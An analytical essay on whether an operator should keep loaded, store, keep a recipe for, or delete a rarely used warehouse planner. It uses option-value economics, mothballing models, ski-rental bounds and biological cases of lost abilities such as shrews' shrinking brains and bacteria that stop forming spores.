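Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, asked how, in general, the prospect of better information should affect today's decision. In an all-or-nothing choice, the value of the irreversible step doesn't depend on how much the agent learns later, because that step leaves it nothing to decide. Better information can only increase the value of holding off. So an agent that would hold off when expecting poor information should also hold off when expecting good information.

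This does not hold for some choices about amounts. In one of Epstein's models, a person divides wealth between spending and saving over three periods, and learns something about investment returns before the second decision. Saving is the flexible choice because spent money cannot be recovered. Better information lets the person invest savings more wisely, which is a reason to save more. But the same savings will also provide for the future better, which is a reason to spend more now. In this model, the prospect of information increases saving if the person's relative risk aversion (a standard measure of dislike of risk) is below 1, and reduces it if it is above 1. The effect on how much capital a firm buys is also ambiguous.

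Deleting a whole planner is all-or-nothing, so Epstein's simple result covers it. Deciding how large a planner to keep, or how much spare computing power to reserve for it, is more like deciding how much to save. An operator who expects good forecasts might reasonably keep a smaller reserve, because the forecasts will show where to use it.

Salanié and Treich (2009) raise a more awkward objection in *Option Value and Flexibility*, where they show that the classic result depends on treating reversal as impossible. They rework Arrow and Fisher's problem as a forest whose owner can cut trees in two periods, and replace the strict limits on cutting with costs that rise smoothly. The prospect of information can then lead the owner to cut either more or fewer trees in the first period, depending on the exact shape of the cost function. Deleting the warehouse planner is also reversible, at a cost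 of 3,000 units.

An operator who deletes the planner today might learn on day 100 that the layout will change. Rebuilding the planner before the change would cost 1,200 units, with no losses from late deliveries. But a stored planner is worth only 975 units, so rebuilding isn't worthwhile. Deletion is therefore effectively irreversible in this case, and the operator can't benefit from the advance notice.

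An early rebuild would be worthwhile if it took less than 750 units of work, even allowing for the smaller amount of work needed for restoration. If it took 500 units, deleting the planner and rebuilding it on bad news would be worth about 31 units, ignoring the time the rebuild takes. Waiting with the planner in storage would still be better, at 121 units, but by less than before. This fits the general condition in *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* that the prospect of learning favours flexibility if information is worth more to a more flexible decision-maker.

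### Money spent on storage is gone too

A supporter of deletion could reply that storage is also irreversible, because the operator never gets the daily unit back. Sunstein (2010) makes the broader point that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time only runs forwards. If so, irreversibility alone is not a reason against deletion.

Wasted storage is a real loss, as the objection says, and the calculation already includes it as the 95.2 units lost in a warehouse that never changes. But an operator who pays for a day's storage can still keep the planner or delete it, while one who has deleted it can only manage without it or pay for a rebuild. Irreversibility matters in the calculation because it removes later choices, and a payment of 1 unit removes hardly any.

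With the plan due on day 100, waiting is worthwhile only if storage costs no more than about 2.04 units a day. An OECD chapter on quasi-option value notes that investment costs can be irreversible too, as when equipment has only one use. If storage required a special machine that cost 300 units and had no resale value, buying it would also be irreversible, and would cost more than the 225.9 units that waiting is worth. Renting the machine until day 100 might avoid the problem.

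### When nobody knows the change rate

The example gives the operator exact probabilities, which real operators rarely have. A warehouse may have records of past closures, but those records are little help in estimating how often unprecedented events will happen.

Waiting has no quasi-option value if the operator will never learn more. The OECD chapter lists the opportunity to learn as a third requirement, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. An operator who stores the planner to wait for more information needs a reason to expect any, such as the owners' plan or a review of similar warehouses. The chance that some might turn up one day doesn't justify storing the planner indefinitely.

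Ordinary option value remains, because it doesn't depend on learning. The operator also doesn't need to know the exact change rate, only whether it is above or below the break-even rate of 1 in 2,950 per day, which is much easier to judge. Someone who has seen comparable warehouses rearranged every three or four years can do so with some confidence, even if they can't predict the details of the next change. But an operator who can't judge even this can't use the formula, and putting a made-up rate into it would only hide the problem.

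### When a change could be fatal

Some changes might destroy an agent that can't plan. No one would then be left to rebuild the planner, so the restoration cost $D$ would seem to be infinite. If it were, any chance of such a change would justify any storage cost. An operator could use this argument to keep every component forever.

However, the loss can't be infinite, because an agent can't lose more than the value of its whole future. Suppose the warehouse agent earns 100 units a day after costs. With a discount rate of 0.001, its entire future is worth 100 ÷ 0.001 = 100,000 units, so $D$ can't exceed that. The break-even rate is then 1 in 99,950 days, or about once in 274 years. Storage at 1 unit a day is clearly worthwhile if a fatal change is likely within a century. If the chance is only 1 in 10 million per day, a day's storage saves 0.01 units on average, and the operator should delete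 the planner unless it has other uses.

The cap depends on the discount rate. At 0.0001 a day, the agent's future would be worth a million units, so much rarer dangers would justify storing the planner. The cap also covers only the agent's own losses. If a badly routed cart could injure someone, the operator has to add that harm to $D$, and the harm may be far greater than the agent's earnings.

The stored planner also has to be able to prevent the disaster. If it loaded in time and found a way out in only one of ten such emergencies, it would save at most a tenth of the agent's future, or 10,000 units. The break-even rate would then be about 1 in 10,000 days, and an operator who expected a fatal change once a century would do better to delete the planner.

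## Choosing between a running planner, a stored one and none

The formula for storing or deleting compares an intact copy of the planner with no planner, but an operator has other choices. The operator can keep the planner loaded for the next cart that needs it, or delete it and keep the materials for building another.

### Levels of storage

Idle processors offer a similar range of choices. A deeper sleep state switches off everything that a shallower one does, and more (*Learning-Augmented Dynamic Power Management with Multiple States via New Ski Rental Bounds*, 2021). Deeper states use less energy but have higher wake-up costs (*Prediction-Specific Design of Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, 2025).

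The options for a planner are to keep it loaded, store it whole, keep only a recipe, or keep nothing. The recipe is the code, data and procedure for training or assembling a planner.

In the warehouse example, suppose the recipe costs 0.1 units a day to keep. It saves the 700 units of design and programming in a full rebuild, which leaves 500 units of work. If that work takes 10 days instead of 30, late deliveries cost another 600 units, so rebuilding from the recipe costs 1,100 units in total.

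| Level | Holding cost per day | Delay | Cost of planning again | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded and ready | 20 | None | 0 | The agent calls it when a rule would do |
| Stored whole | 1 | Up to a day | 50 | The copy no longer runs |
| Stored as a recipe | 0.1 | 10 days | 1,100 | The new planner differs from the old one |
| Nothing | 0 | 30 days | 3,000 | The rebuild fails or comes too late |

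Storing the planner whole saves 19 units a day compared with keeping it loaded, but each reload adds 50. Keeping it loaded is therefore better only if the agent needs it more than 19 ÷ 50 = 0.38 times a day, or about once every two and a half days. A week-long corridor closure counts as one use, because the operator loads the planner once and leaves it running until the corridor reopens.

That threshold holds only if a short delay does little harm. If each delay also did 500 units of harm, perhaps because carts were blocking a fire exit, the threshold would fall to 19 ÷ 550, or about once a month. An agent that has to plan within seconds can't use a stored planner.

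By the same arithmetic, keeping a whole copy takes 0.9 units a day more than keeping the recipe but saves 1,050 units when a change comes, so it is better if changes come more often than once in 1,167 days. At the example's rate of once in 1,000 days, it saves a net of only 0.15 units a day. Keeping the recipe is better than keeping nothing unless changes are rarer than once in 19,000 days, or 52 years.

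Having a recipe changes some of the earlier advice. An operator who had a 0.3 chance of being in a changing warehouse and could only watch for changes did best to delete the planner at once. The recipe saves 0.3 × 0.001 × 1,900 = 0.57 units a day and costs 0.1, so that operator should delete the planner but keep the recipe.

A recipe isn't always cheap to store, however. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), Meta's report on a language model designed for consumer hardware, gives the size of the finished weights as 55.7 gigabytes. Meta trained the model on a large collection of documents, code and images, and for most of that training the model learned to match the 256 highest-scoring predictions that a larger model, Muse Spark, had made for each piece of text. The recipe therefore includes Muse Spark's predictions as well as the training data, and it probably takes up more space than the weights. For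 a network like this, storing the weights is likely to cost less than storing the recipe and to make the network quicker to restore.

### A brain that shrinks for the winter

Common shrews, which are small, active all year and short of food in winter, save energy in a similar way. Their brains shrink in autumn and partly regrow in spring. In *Profound seasonal changes in brain size and architecture in the common shrew* (2018), Lázaro, Hertel and colleagues measured brain sections from ten young summer animals, ten winter animals and ten adults from the following spring and summer, and adjusted the volumes for body size.

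| Part of the brain | Summer to winter | Winter to next spring and summer |
|---|---|---|
| Whole hemisphere | −16.1% | +9.8% |
| Hypothalamus | −31.6% | +47.8% |
| Thalamus | −27.9% | +27.5% |
| Hippocampus | −9.5% | +8.4% |
| Neocortex | −27.7% | +3.7% |

The percentages in the last column are relative to the smaller winter volume, so the hypothalamus returned to its original size, while the whole hemisphere regained about half of what it had lost. The neocortex regained only a tenth, and that increase is statistically uncertain. The measurements required killing the animals, so each stage used different ones and the figures compare averages rather than track individual brains.

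The instructions for regrowing a shrew's brain last through the winter. Lázaro and colleagues point out that the brain starts shrinking before winter, so the shrinkage can't be a direct response to cold or hunger and is probably genetically encoded. *Captivity alters behaviour but not seasonal brain size change* supports this, finding that shrews kept in semi-natural captivity for six months did not differ significantly from wild shrews in winter brain volume. But the estimate was imprecise, and the captive shrews' brains could have shrunk by anything from half the usual amount to nearly twice as much.

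The shrew's winter brain is also closer to a compressed copy of its summer brain than to a set of instructions for growing a new one. In *Programmed seasonal brain shrinkage in the common shrew via water loss*, Baldoni, Reisert and colleagues (2025) scanned brains from both seasons and counted cells. Brain volume was about 9% lower in winter and the cells contained less water, but there was no sign of neuron loss. The study didn't examine regrowth, and differences in water content between brains didn't clearly account for differences in shrinkage, so part of the mechanism remains unknown.

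Shrews learn less well in winter, while they are making this saving. Lázaro and colleagues cite a learning test in which winter shrews did worse than both young summer animals and spring adults. The spring adults did better even though their neocortex had hardly regrown, which suggests that an operator should judge a restored planner by how well it plans, not by whether every part is back. Spring comes at a predictable time, so the shrew can rebuild on a schedule. A schedule would be of little use in the warehouse, where the corridor may close on any day in the next ten years.

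### Idle ships and the range of inaction

Owners of ships and mines regularly decide whether to keep running them when they may not be profitable today. In 1989 the economist Avinash Dixit published a standard model of this choice. *Entry, Exit and Scrapping Decisions with Investment Lags* (Sødal, 2001) derives it more simply. In the model, a firm has a fixed running cost and sells at a price that moves randomly over time. It pays $A$ to start producing and $B$ to stop.

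The best policy consists of two prices. An idle firm should start when the price rises to the upper one, and a running firm should stop when it falls to the lower one. Let $R$ and $L$ be the expected revenue from producing for ever, starting from the upper and the lower price, and let $C$ be the cost of producing for ever, all in present values. An idle firm at the lower price is then worth

$$W=Q_{\text{up}}\big[R-A-C+Q_{\text{down}}\,(C-B-L+W)\big]$$

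$Q_{\text{up}}$ is the average discount for the time the price takes to climb from the lower threshold to the upper one, and $Q_{\text{down}}$ is the average discount for the fall back. When the price reaches the upper threshold, the firm gains $R$ and pays to start and to produce. When the price falls to the lower threshold, the firm saves $C$, pays to stop, gives up $L$ and is back where it began, which is why $W$ appears on both sides. The owner chooses the two thresholds that maximize $W$.

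Sødal's numerical examples use a running cost of 20 a year and a discount rate of 5%. An owner who ignored future price movements would start when the price covered the running cost plus interest on the starting cost. The owner would stop when the loss from running exceeded the interest on the stopping cost. The table compares these thresholds with the best ones.

| Cost of each switch | Yearly price volatility | Stop below: simple / best | Start above: simple / best |
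|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 19.95 / 18.88 | 20.05 / 21.21 |
| 144 | 5% | 12.80 / 10.94 | 27.20 / 31.85 |
| 144 | 20% | 12.80 / 7.46 | 27.20 / 48.82 |

The firm should keep doing what it is doing while the price is between the levels at which it should start and stop running. At a price of 19.50 in the first case, an idle firm should stay idle and a running one should keep running at a loss. The range is wide even when switching costs only a twentieth of a year's running costs, because a price change that favours switching may soon reverse and force the owner to pay to switch again. More volatile prices make the range wider.

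This improves on the warehouse's simple threshold. Keeping the planner loaded costs 19 units a day more than keeping it stored, so the simple rule is to load it when its plans are worth more than 19 units a day and store it when they are worth less. Suppose that this daily worth changes randomly by about 2% a day, loading costs 50 units, moving the planner to storage costs nothing, and the discount rate is still 0.001 a day. Under Dixit's model, the operator should then load the planner when its plans are worth more than about 21 units a day and store it when they are worth less than about 17. At 18 units, the operator should leave the planner in its current state.

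### Mothballing or scrapping

A shipowner can also scrap a ship or mothball it, which means laying it up with a small crew so that it can return to service. Dixit added these options in an earlier, unpublished paper. Mothballing only makes sense if it costs less than sailing, but Sødal stresses that this isn't enough. Laying up a ship and bringing it back also cost money, so it may be better to sail at a loss until scrapping becomes worthwhile.

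The choice depends partly on how long a replacement takes to build. In one of Sødal's examples, a new ship costs as much as running one for two years, and mothballing a ship costs a tenth as much as running it. Mothballing is never worthwhile if a new ship is available immediately or within a year, but it sometimes is if building takes two years.

A new medium-sized oil tanker costs nine times as much as a year of operating it, and a year of operation costs almost nine times as much as a year in mothballs. The price of a new tanker would therefore pay for about 80 years in mothballs. Even so, in the model without a building delay, mothballing would stop being worthwhile if it cost 40% more than estimated. With a three-year delay, that threshold rises to 50%.

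*Hysteresis due to irreversible exit* (Guerra, Kort and colleagues, 2018) examines a firm that can either mothball or leave the market permanently. The best strategy includes mothballing only if the price has a strong enough trend and is uncertain enough.

Guerra and colleagues found that when mothballing is worthwhile, there is a range of prices at which the firm should produce at a loss while it waits. If the price falls further, the firm should leave for good, but if it rises enough, the firm should mothball. A price rise probably justifies stopping production because it makes recovery more likely, so it becomes worth paying to keep the plant for later.

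Most of the quantities have a counterpart in the warehouse.

| Ship | Planner | Warehouse figure |
|---|---|---|
| Freight rate | What plans are worth each day | Varies |
| Cost of sailing | Keeping the planner loaded | 20 a day |
| Cost of mothballing | Keeping the planner stored | 1 a day |
| Cost of returning to service | Reactivation | 50 |
| Price of a new ship and losses while it is built | Restoration | 3,000 |

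The delay in rebuilding matters here too. If the operator could rebuild the planner instantly, restoring it would take only the 1,200 units of work, and storing it would gain 0.15 units a day instead of 1.95. If plans will probably never be worth more than they are now, and there is little uncertainty about it, the operator should skip storage and delete the planner once running it is no longer worthwhile. This directly parallels the finding of Guerra and colleagues.

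The comparison fails in several places. For example, freight rates move more or less continuously, but a corridor closes suddenly and can raise the value of plans far above any threshold. The range of inaction is useful for slow changes, such as a supplier's deliveries gradually crowding the north corridor.

A shipowner can also look up the freight rate while the ship is idle, but the warehouse operator can only learn what a stored planner's plans would be worth today by having it make some.

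The biggest difference between a planner and a ship is that the planner can be copied. A ship is either at sea or laid up, but an operator can run one copy of the planner and store another, so deleting the loaded copy loses nothing permanently. A tanker can also be sold second-hand or for its steel, while a planner built for one warehouse may have no buyer.

### Deleting after a fixed time

An operator who can't estimate the change rate can still limit the loss from a bad decision. The standard example is a skier who doesn't know how many days the season will last and must choose between renting skis each day and buying them. The usual rule is to rent until the total rent equals the purchase price, then buy. Deciding when to put an idle processor to sleep is the same problem, where the energy it uses while awake corresponds to the rent.

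For the warehouse, storing the planner is like renting. It costs 1 unit a day. Deletion stops the payments but adds $D-A=2{,}950$ units to the bill when a change comes. If the change comes on day $T$, someone who knew this in advance would either store the planner until then, paying $T+50$ in all, or delete it today and pay 3,000. The best cost in hindsight is therefore

$$\min(T+50,\;3{,}000)$$

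The break-even rule is to store the planner for 2,950 days, about eight years, and then delete it. If the change comes within that time, the operator pays $T+50$, the same as the best cost in hindsight. If it comes later, the operator pays 2,950 for storage and 3,000 for restoration, a total of 5,950, which is 1.98 times the best cost.

No other fixed deletion date gives a better guarantee. An operator who deletes the planner after 1,000 days could face a change the next day and incur a total cost of about 4,000 units, 3.8 times the roughly 1,050 it would have cost to store the planner one day longer. An operator who waits 6,000 days could incur 9,000 instead of 3,000.

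*Improving the Bounds of the Online Dynamic Power Management Problem* (2022) defines the competitive ratio as the worst-case ratio between the energy a rule uses and the energy someone who knew the future would use. For a device with one sleep state, *Learning-Augmented Dynamic Power Management* gives the best possible ratio as 2 for a fixed rule and about 1.58 for a randomized rule.

A randomised rule for the warehouse would draw the deletion date from the first 2,950 days, with later dates more likely and an average of day 1,717. If the change came after day 2,950, the operator would pay 1,717 + 3,000 = 4,717 units on average, compared with 5,950 under the fixed rule. If the change came earlier, the operator might already have deleted the planner, so the randomised rule lowers the average cost in the worst case but raises it in some ordinary cases.

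The same rule can cover the recipe. The operator would store the whole planner for 1,167 days, then keep only the recipe until day 19,000, and then delete that too. Whatever day the change comes, the holding costs paid by then are less than the best cost in hindsight, and planning again from the current level costs no more than that best cost. The total is therefore always less than twice the best cost. Day 19,000 is 52 years away, so the operator of an actual warehouse would probably never delete the recipe.

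These guarantees depend on a change eventually coming. If none ever does, the best decision in hindsight is to delete the planner today, which loses nothing. Following the break-even rule loses 2,950 units, which exceeds any multiple of zero. The operator can still say that the loss won't exceed 2,950 units, but not that it is at most twice the minimum.

Discounting causes a similar problem. At a discount rate of 0.001 a day, the break-even date moves earlier, to day 1,374, because a distant rebuild costs less in present value. An operator who follows the rule and faces a change on day 3,000 pays about six times the lowest possible cost in present value. Almost all of that goes on early storage, to avoid a rebuild cost that is small in present value.

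If restoration is impossible, $D$ is infinite and the break-even date never comes. Under the rule, the operator should then keep the planner in storage forever, however unlikely a change may be. Capping $D$ at the 100,000 units that the warehouse agent can lose puts the break-even date about 274 years from now, which makes no practical difference.

Worst-case rules are therefore a poor substitute for knowing how often changes come. If the operator knew that changes came at a rate of 1 in 10,000 per day, deleting the planner today would save about 1,800 units on average compared with following the break-even rule. If the operator knew the rate was 1 in 1,000 per day, they would never delete the planner, because even eight years without a change would give them no reason to revise a rate they already knew.

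Newer rules combine a forecast with protection against a bad one. *Prediction-Specific Design* describes a test of one such rule on recorded device activity, using the four power states of an IBM mobile hard drive. The rule usually came closer to the best possible result in hindsight than the classic randomised rule or a rule that trusted the forecast completely. A warehouse operator may see only two or three relevant changes in a career, and so has much less chance to check the quality of forecasts than the designer of a hard drive, which goes idle many times.

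### Why not just keep a copy?

A software developer may object that this problem is unreal because storing a file costs almost nothing, whereas a ship in mothballs needs a berth and a crew. If storage cost a thousandth of a unit per day, keeping the planner would be worthwhile even if a change came only once in 8,000 years. Developers could then keep a copy indefinitely, without using Dixit's thresholds or setting a deletion date.

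This objection is correct for many programs, and their operators should keep the copy. It doesn't affect the choice between a loaded planner and a stored one, since the 20 units a day go to memory and readiness. But it means that anyone arguing for deletion has to identify a drawback of keeping the copy other than the disk space it uses.

The most common cost of storing a planner is upkeep. A stored copy can stop working if no one maintains it, and the 1 unit a day in the example is meant to cover keeping it usable. If an engineer tests the planner every 90 days and each test costs 90 units, testing uses the whole budget and leaves nothing for disk space.

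A small device may not have room to load both a planner and a separate set of rules. Meta designed Muse Glimmer for machines with 24 or 32 gigabytes of memory, which can't hold the full 55.7 gigabytes of weights, so it stored each weight with fewer bits. The version for 32-gigabyte machines takes 19.65 gigabytes and averaged 75.6% on 15 tests, compared with 75.7% for the original. But two models of that size would need 39.3 gigabytes, so a designer couldn't load one as the planner and another as the rules. The planner could still be stored on a disk or a server if the device can access one when it needs the planner, though a robot working underground might not have that access.

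The expected loss from theft of a stored planner can exceed the cost of storing it. A planner that knows the layout of a warehouse and can direct its carts would be useful to a thief or a saboteur. Suppose there is a 1 in 100,000 chance per day that someone steals the stored copy and does 200,000 units of damage. The expected loss is 2 units a day, which brings the total cost with storage to 3. The copy saves only 2.95, so the operator should delete it. This applies only if deletion removes the danger, which it doesn't if the thief can get an equally good planner elsewhere.

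A loaded planner may also interfere by overriding a good rule or making the agent hesitate. A planner stored on disk doesn't cause this problem. Interference is harder to avoid when the planner and the rules share one network. The operator can save a copy of the entire network, but the working version keeps changing and may need regular practice to keep planning, which takes training time away from the rules.

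### Fast and slow modes in one network

Muse Glimmer uses a single set of weights for both quick answers and longer reasoning. A line in its instructions sets its reasoning strength to low, medium, high or xhigh. The low setting is for simple factual questions and involves minimal deliberation. The high setting is the default for tasks in which the model has to plan a sequence of actions with software tools, interpret the results and backtrack if necessary. Longer reasoning isn't always planning in the strict sense, since the model may not be predicting the consequences of different actions, but it is the slow and general part of this system.

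Meta trained these settings with reinforcement learning. It divided the model's attempts at each problem into groups and penalised long answers according to each group's assigned strength. Including all the strengths did not harm performance at the higher ones, and it improved the length of their reasoning. This is evidence against serious interference between fast and slow modes, although the report gives no figures for the comparison.

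Training took longer because each step included fewer attempts at high strength. According to *Muse Glimmer 30B*, those attempts are the main source of new abilities, which then spread to the lower strengths. Meta therefore reserved some problems for the higher strengths. If this is typical, an agent that lost its slow mode would also lose a way of improving its fast one. A calculation that counted only the planner's use in emergencies would then undervalue it.

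Choosing the low setting saves computation on each answer, but the full set of weights stays in memory. This is like the warehouse operator no longer calling the planner but still paying to keep it loaded. Switching back takes only one line of text. There is no separate planner to store or delete, so the choice between levels arises only if the operator considers replacing the whole network with a smaller one that can only answer quickly.

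### The case for deletion

One argument for deleting the planner is that storing it has a certain cost but only a possible benefit. In the example, the gain of 1.95 units a day from storage depends on the assumed change rate and restoration cost, and on the stored planner working. Each of these assumptions could easily be too optimistic.

Suppose the landlord guarantees the layout, so the chance of a relevant change is 1 in 10,000 per day. An outside company offers to supply a new planner for 1,000 units, including losses from the delay. The stored planner was built for old carts and has only an even chance of handling whatever change occurs. When a change comes, the operator pays 50 units to reactivate it and half the time has to buy a new one anyway, for an average of 550 units. Storage therefore saves 450 units per change, or 0.045 units a day, but costs 1 unit a day. Keeping the recipe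 is no better, because following it would cost 1,100 units, more than buying from the outside company.

The cost of restoration may also fall with time. If better tools halve it every two years, it will drop from 3,000 units to 1,050 in about three years. After that, storing the planner is not worthwhile even at the original change rate. A planner built at the time of the change would also use current methods and fit the current warehouse, while an old copy might not.

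A short remaining life also counts against storage. If making and testing a reliable copy takes 100 units, recovering them at 1.95 units a day takes about 51 days of storage, so storage isn't worthwhile for an operator who is closing the warehouse next month.

An agent without a planner is also easier to check. An inspector can read a modest set of rules and see what each one does, whereas a planner can produce routes nobody has considered. The operator may be willing to give up flexibility for an agent that is easier to check, particularly where a cart could injure someone. A stored planner keeps most of this advantage as long as it isn't loaded, but the inspector then has to examine whatever could load it.

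The argument for keeping a planner applies equally to any other component that might be useful one day. The warehouse agent earns 100 units a day after costs. A hundred unused components at 1 unit a day each would use up all of that, even though each seems a small expense. The operator can afford to keep the planner only if it is willing to delete components with a weaker case for being kept, and in some warehouses the planner will be one of those.

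## Keeping a stored planner in working order

Storing the warehouse planner is worth 975 units more than deleting it, but only if the copy still works when the operator loads it. Suppose that stored copies fail at a rate $\mu$ of 1 in 1,000 per day and nobody checks them. Relevant changes come at the same rate, so the copy has an even chance of failing before the first one. An operator with a failed copy has paid for storage and has to rebuild the planner anyway. The advantage of storing over deleting becomes

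$$\frac{\lambda(D-A)}{\lambda+r+\mu}-\frac{k}{\lambda+r}=\frac{2.95}{0.003}-\frac{1}{0.002}\approx483$$

The first term is the expected saving on the rebuild, and the second is the cost of storing the planner until the change. Neglect therefore removes about half of the planner's option value.

### How a stored planner fails

A disk fault can damage the planner's file, or someone can save another file over it. A checksum, a short number calculated from a file's contents, detects both, because if the number has changed, the file has too. If the planner and the rules share one network, further training on the rules can also overwrite the planner, though it doesn't change any weights left out of that training.

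An undamaged planner file can still contain an outdated model of the world. Suppose the warehouse has 30 corridors and the owners alter one a year, perhaps by making it one-way. The rules handle each small change, so nobody loads the planner. After three years, its map is wrong about three corridors. If a typical route uses five corridors, chosen more or less at random, about 43% of routes include at least one of the three. The planner would run normally but produce bad routes for many trips.

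The systems the planner connects to can change as well. It reads data from sensors and sends commands to carts, and the operator may replace either while the planner is in storage. If the old carts took speeds as a percentage of their maximum and the new ones expect metres per second, the carts will misread or reject the planner's commands. The planner also relies on other software, and an engineer who updates that software to support the rules could break the planner and would have no reason to notice.

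Finally, someone may delete the planner to save space. Nobody opens its file for a year or more, so a cleanup routine for unused files will select it, and a new manager looking for savings may too. A note stored with the file can help if it explains what the planner is for, who is responsible for it and when they last tested it.

### Why unused abilities disappear

Evolutionary biologists have worked out how long a rarely used ability is likely to last. They use "plasticity" to mean an organism's ability to change its body or behaviour to suit its surroundings, not a network's ability to learn. *The loss of adaptive plasticity during long periods of environmental stasis* (Masel, King and Maughan, 2007) models a population in which plasticity is useful only when the environment changes. These changes occur at a rate $\theta$ per generation and kill every individual without plasticity. Between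 changes, mutations destroy the ability at a rate $m$ per generation, and individuals without it have a reproductive advantage $s$ because they don't have to maintain it.

Let $\tau$ be the average time a population takes to lose its plasticity if the environment never changes. Masel and colleagues found that it depends mainly on

$$\frac{1}{m+s/2}$$

The size of the population matters surprisingly little, because $\tau$ grows only with its logarithm.

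The paper then gives the minimum $\tau$ for a population to keep its plasticity for at least 100 million generations on average. In a single large population, $\tau$ has to exceed $18/\theta$, but in a population divided into a modest number of groups, it only has to exceed $1.3/\theta$. If the environment changes once in 1,000 generations on average ($\theta = 0.001$), these limits are 18,000 and 1,300 generations.

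A single population needs such a wide margin because the changes come at random, so some gaps between them are much longer than average. By a rough calculation, if losing plasticity took exactly 5,000 generations, about one gap in 150 would be long enough for the loss to happen. Over 100 million generations there would be about 100,000 gaps, so the population would almost certainly lose its plasticity and then die out at the next change. If the loss took 18,000 generations, only about one gap in 66 million would be long enough.

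The limits also show that even a small saving can cause the ability to be lost. If we ignore the effect of population size, a $\tau$ of 18,000 generations requires $m+s/2$ to be below 1 in 18,000. Even with no harmful mutations, a single population could not keep the ability if losing it gave an advantage of about 0.011%. The divided population could tolerate an advantage of about 0.15%.

The groups in a divided population presumably do better because one that has kept the ability can repopulate places where others have died out. An operator can imitate this by keeping copies of the planner in separate places and replacing any that fail. Without replacement, extra copies help much less. If each of $n$ copies fails independently at rate $\mu$, the average time until the last one fails is

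$$\frac{1}{\mu}\left(1+\frac12+\cdots+\frac1n\right)$$

At the warehouse's failure rate, one copy lasts 1,000 days on average, two last 1,500 and ten last only about 2,900. The average time until all $n$ copies have failed grows roughly with the logarithm of $n$, much as $\tau$ does with population size.

### Bacteria that stop making spores

Some bacteria survive starvation by forming spores, which can stay dormant for very long periods. Bacteria don't use this ability where food is plentiful, and several groups have lost it.

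Karakoç, Shoemaker and Lennon (2026), in *Evolutionary bioenergetics of sporulation*, estimated the energy the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* needs to form and revive a spore, measured in molecules of ATP, which cells use to carry energy. Forming a spore takes about 2.4 billion molecules and reviving it about 6.8 billion, nearly three times as many. An active cell that isn't growing uses about 1.2 billion an hour, so forming a spore saves energy only if the bad period lasts more than about 7.7 hours. If the active cell can cut its consumption to a hundredth, that minimum rises to about 32 days.

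A spore also can't revive on its own energy. The first stage of revival takes about 760 million ATP molecules, but the spore contains the equivalent of only about 2,000. It carries proteins and carbon compounds that it can break down immediately to supply perhaps another 210 million, and the rest has to come from outside. Similarly, a stored planner needs its supporting software kept with it, and someone still has to supply a current map.

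Karakoç and colleagues then considered how bacteria lose the genes for making spores. One possibility is neutral decay, in which random mutations damage genes that no longer matter. The other is selection for deletions, because a cell with less DNA uses less energy to copy it. They compared the rates at which the two kinds of change spread through a population:

$$\frac{\text{deletions}}{\text{neutral substitutions}}=\frac{2N_es}{1-e^{-2N_es}}\times\frac{U_{\text{del}}}{U_{\text{sub}}}$$

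$N_e$ is the effective population size, $s$ is the advantage of the deletion, and $U_{\text{del}}$ and $U_{\text{sub}}$ are the rates at which deletions and single-letter substitutions arise. The first factor measures how much selection helps a deletion to spread, and equals 1 if the deletion brings no advantage. Substitutions arise about 2.8 times as often as deletions, so selection has to offset that difference. According to the estimates, it does when a deletion removes about 1,000 letters of DNA, the typical length of a gene.

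The genes in this calculation are switched off, so the only benefit of losing them is not having to copy them. An ability can therefore be lost because of a tiny but constant burden if it provides no benefit in the meantime.

Laboratory evidence points more towards decay. *Increased Fitness and Alteration of Metabolic Pathways during Bacillus subtilis Evolution* (Maughan and Nicholson, 2011) describes five populations that grew for 6,000 generations in conditions that suppressed spore formation. All five lost the ability to form spores. *The Roles of Mutation Accumulation and Selection in Loss of Sporulation* (Maughan, Masel and colleagues, 2007) reports that neutral decay alone could explain the loss in four of the five. *Transcriptome Divergence and the Loss of Plasticity in Bacillus subtilis* (Maughan, Birky and Nicholson, 2008) rules out large deletions as the cause, which leaves smaller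 mutations.

These findings don't contradict the 2026 calculation, which concerns what selection can do over much longer periods. The speed of the loss is harder to explain, because Karakoç and colleagues cite models in which neutral decay takes about 100 million generations. High mutation rates may be part of the answer. Masel and Maughan (2007), in *Mutations Leading to Loss of Sporulation Ability in Bacillus subtilis*, measured a rate of 0.003 for harmful mutations in a population that mutated unusually fast, which makes $1/m$ only about 330 generations. A single mutation in the right place can also disable an ability long before all its genes have decayed.

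The weak point is often the switch that starts the process. In one of the strains that Maughan, Birky and Nicholson examined, spore formation never began. *Phosphorelay changes and plasticity underlie the life history evolution of Bacillus subtilis* (Sagarin, Ouanemalay and colleagues, 2025) reports the same weak point after only about 110 generations. The bacteria were moved to fresh food every 56 hours, which left a short period of scarcity in each cycle. Spore formation declined but didn't disappear. All five isolates that formed fewer spores had mutations in the chain of signals that starts the process, four of them in the same gene. A minority of colonies kept forming spores efficiently, and some of these had no mutations at all. Bacteria that always have plenty of food usually lose the ability completely, so occasional scarcity may have helped to preserve it.

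Damage to a shared part can disable several abilities at once. In *Rampant loss of social traits during domestication*, Barreto, Cordeiro and colleagues (2020) grew five populations of a wild strain of the same species in the laboratory. Within a week, one mutation in a gene that regulates many others had weakened the bacteria's ability to swarm, form biofilms and secrete enzymes, and had changed when they formed spores. The mutant grew better in its new surroundings, and all five populations acquired mutations in that gene. In the warehouse, an update to the cart-control software could improve the daily routine while breaking both the planner and the code that loads it.

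### Copepods and fruit flies

Animal experiments have given conflicting results on how quickly an unused ability disappears. Brennan, deMayo and colleagues (2022) studied copepods, tiny marine crustaceans, in *Loss of transcriptional plasticity but sustained adaptive capacity after adaptation*. They kept four populations in present-day conditions and four in warmer, more acidic water for 20 generations, then moved part of each to the other conditions.

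In the first generation after the move, copepods from present-day conditions changed the activity of 20% of their genes, while those from warm water changed only 1.6%. Brennan and colleagues also found that warm-water copepods moved to their ancestors' conditions produced 48% fewer eggs than those that stayed in warm water, while copepods that moved the other way produced as many as before.

By the third generation, the copepods that were moved back to present-day conditions had the gene activity typical of those conditions. But the frequencies of their gene variants had shifted and their genetic diversity had fallen, which suggests that they readapted by evolving again. This is more like rebuilding a planner than loading a stored one.

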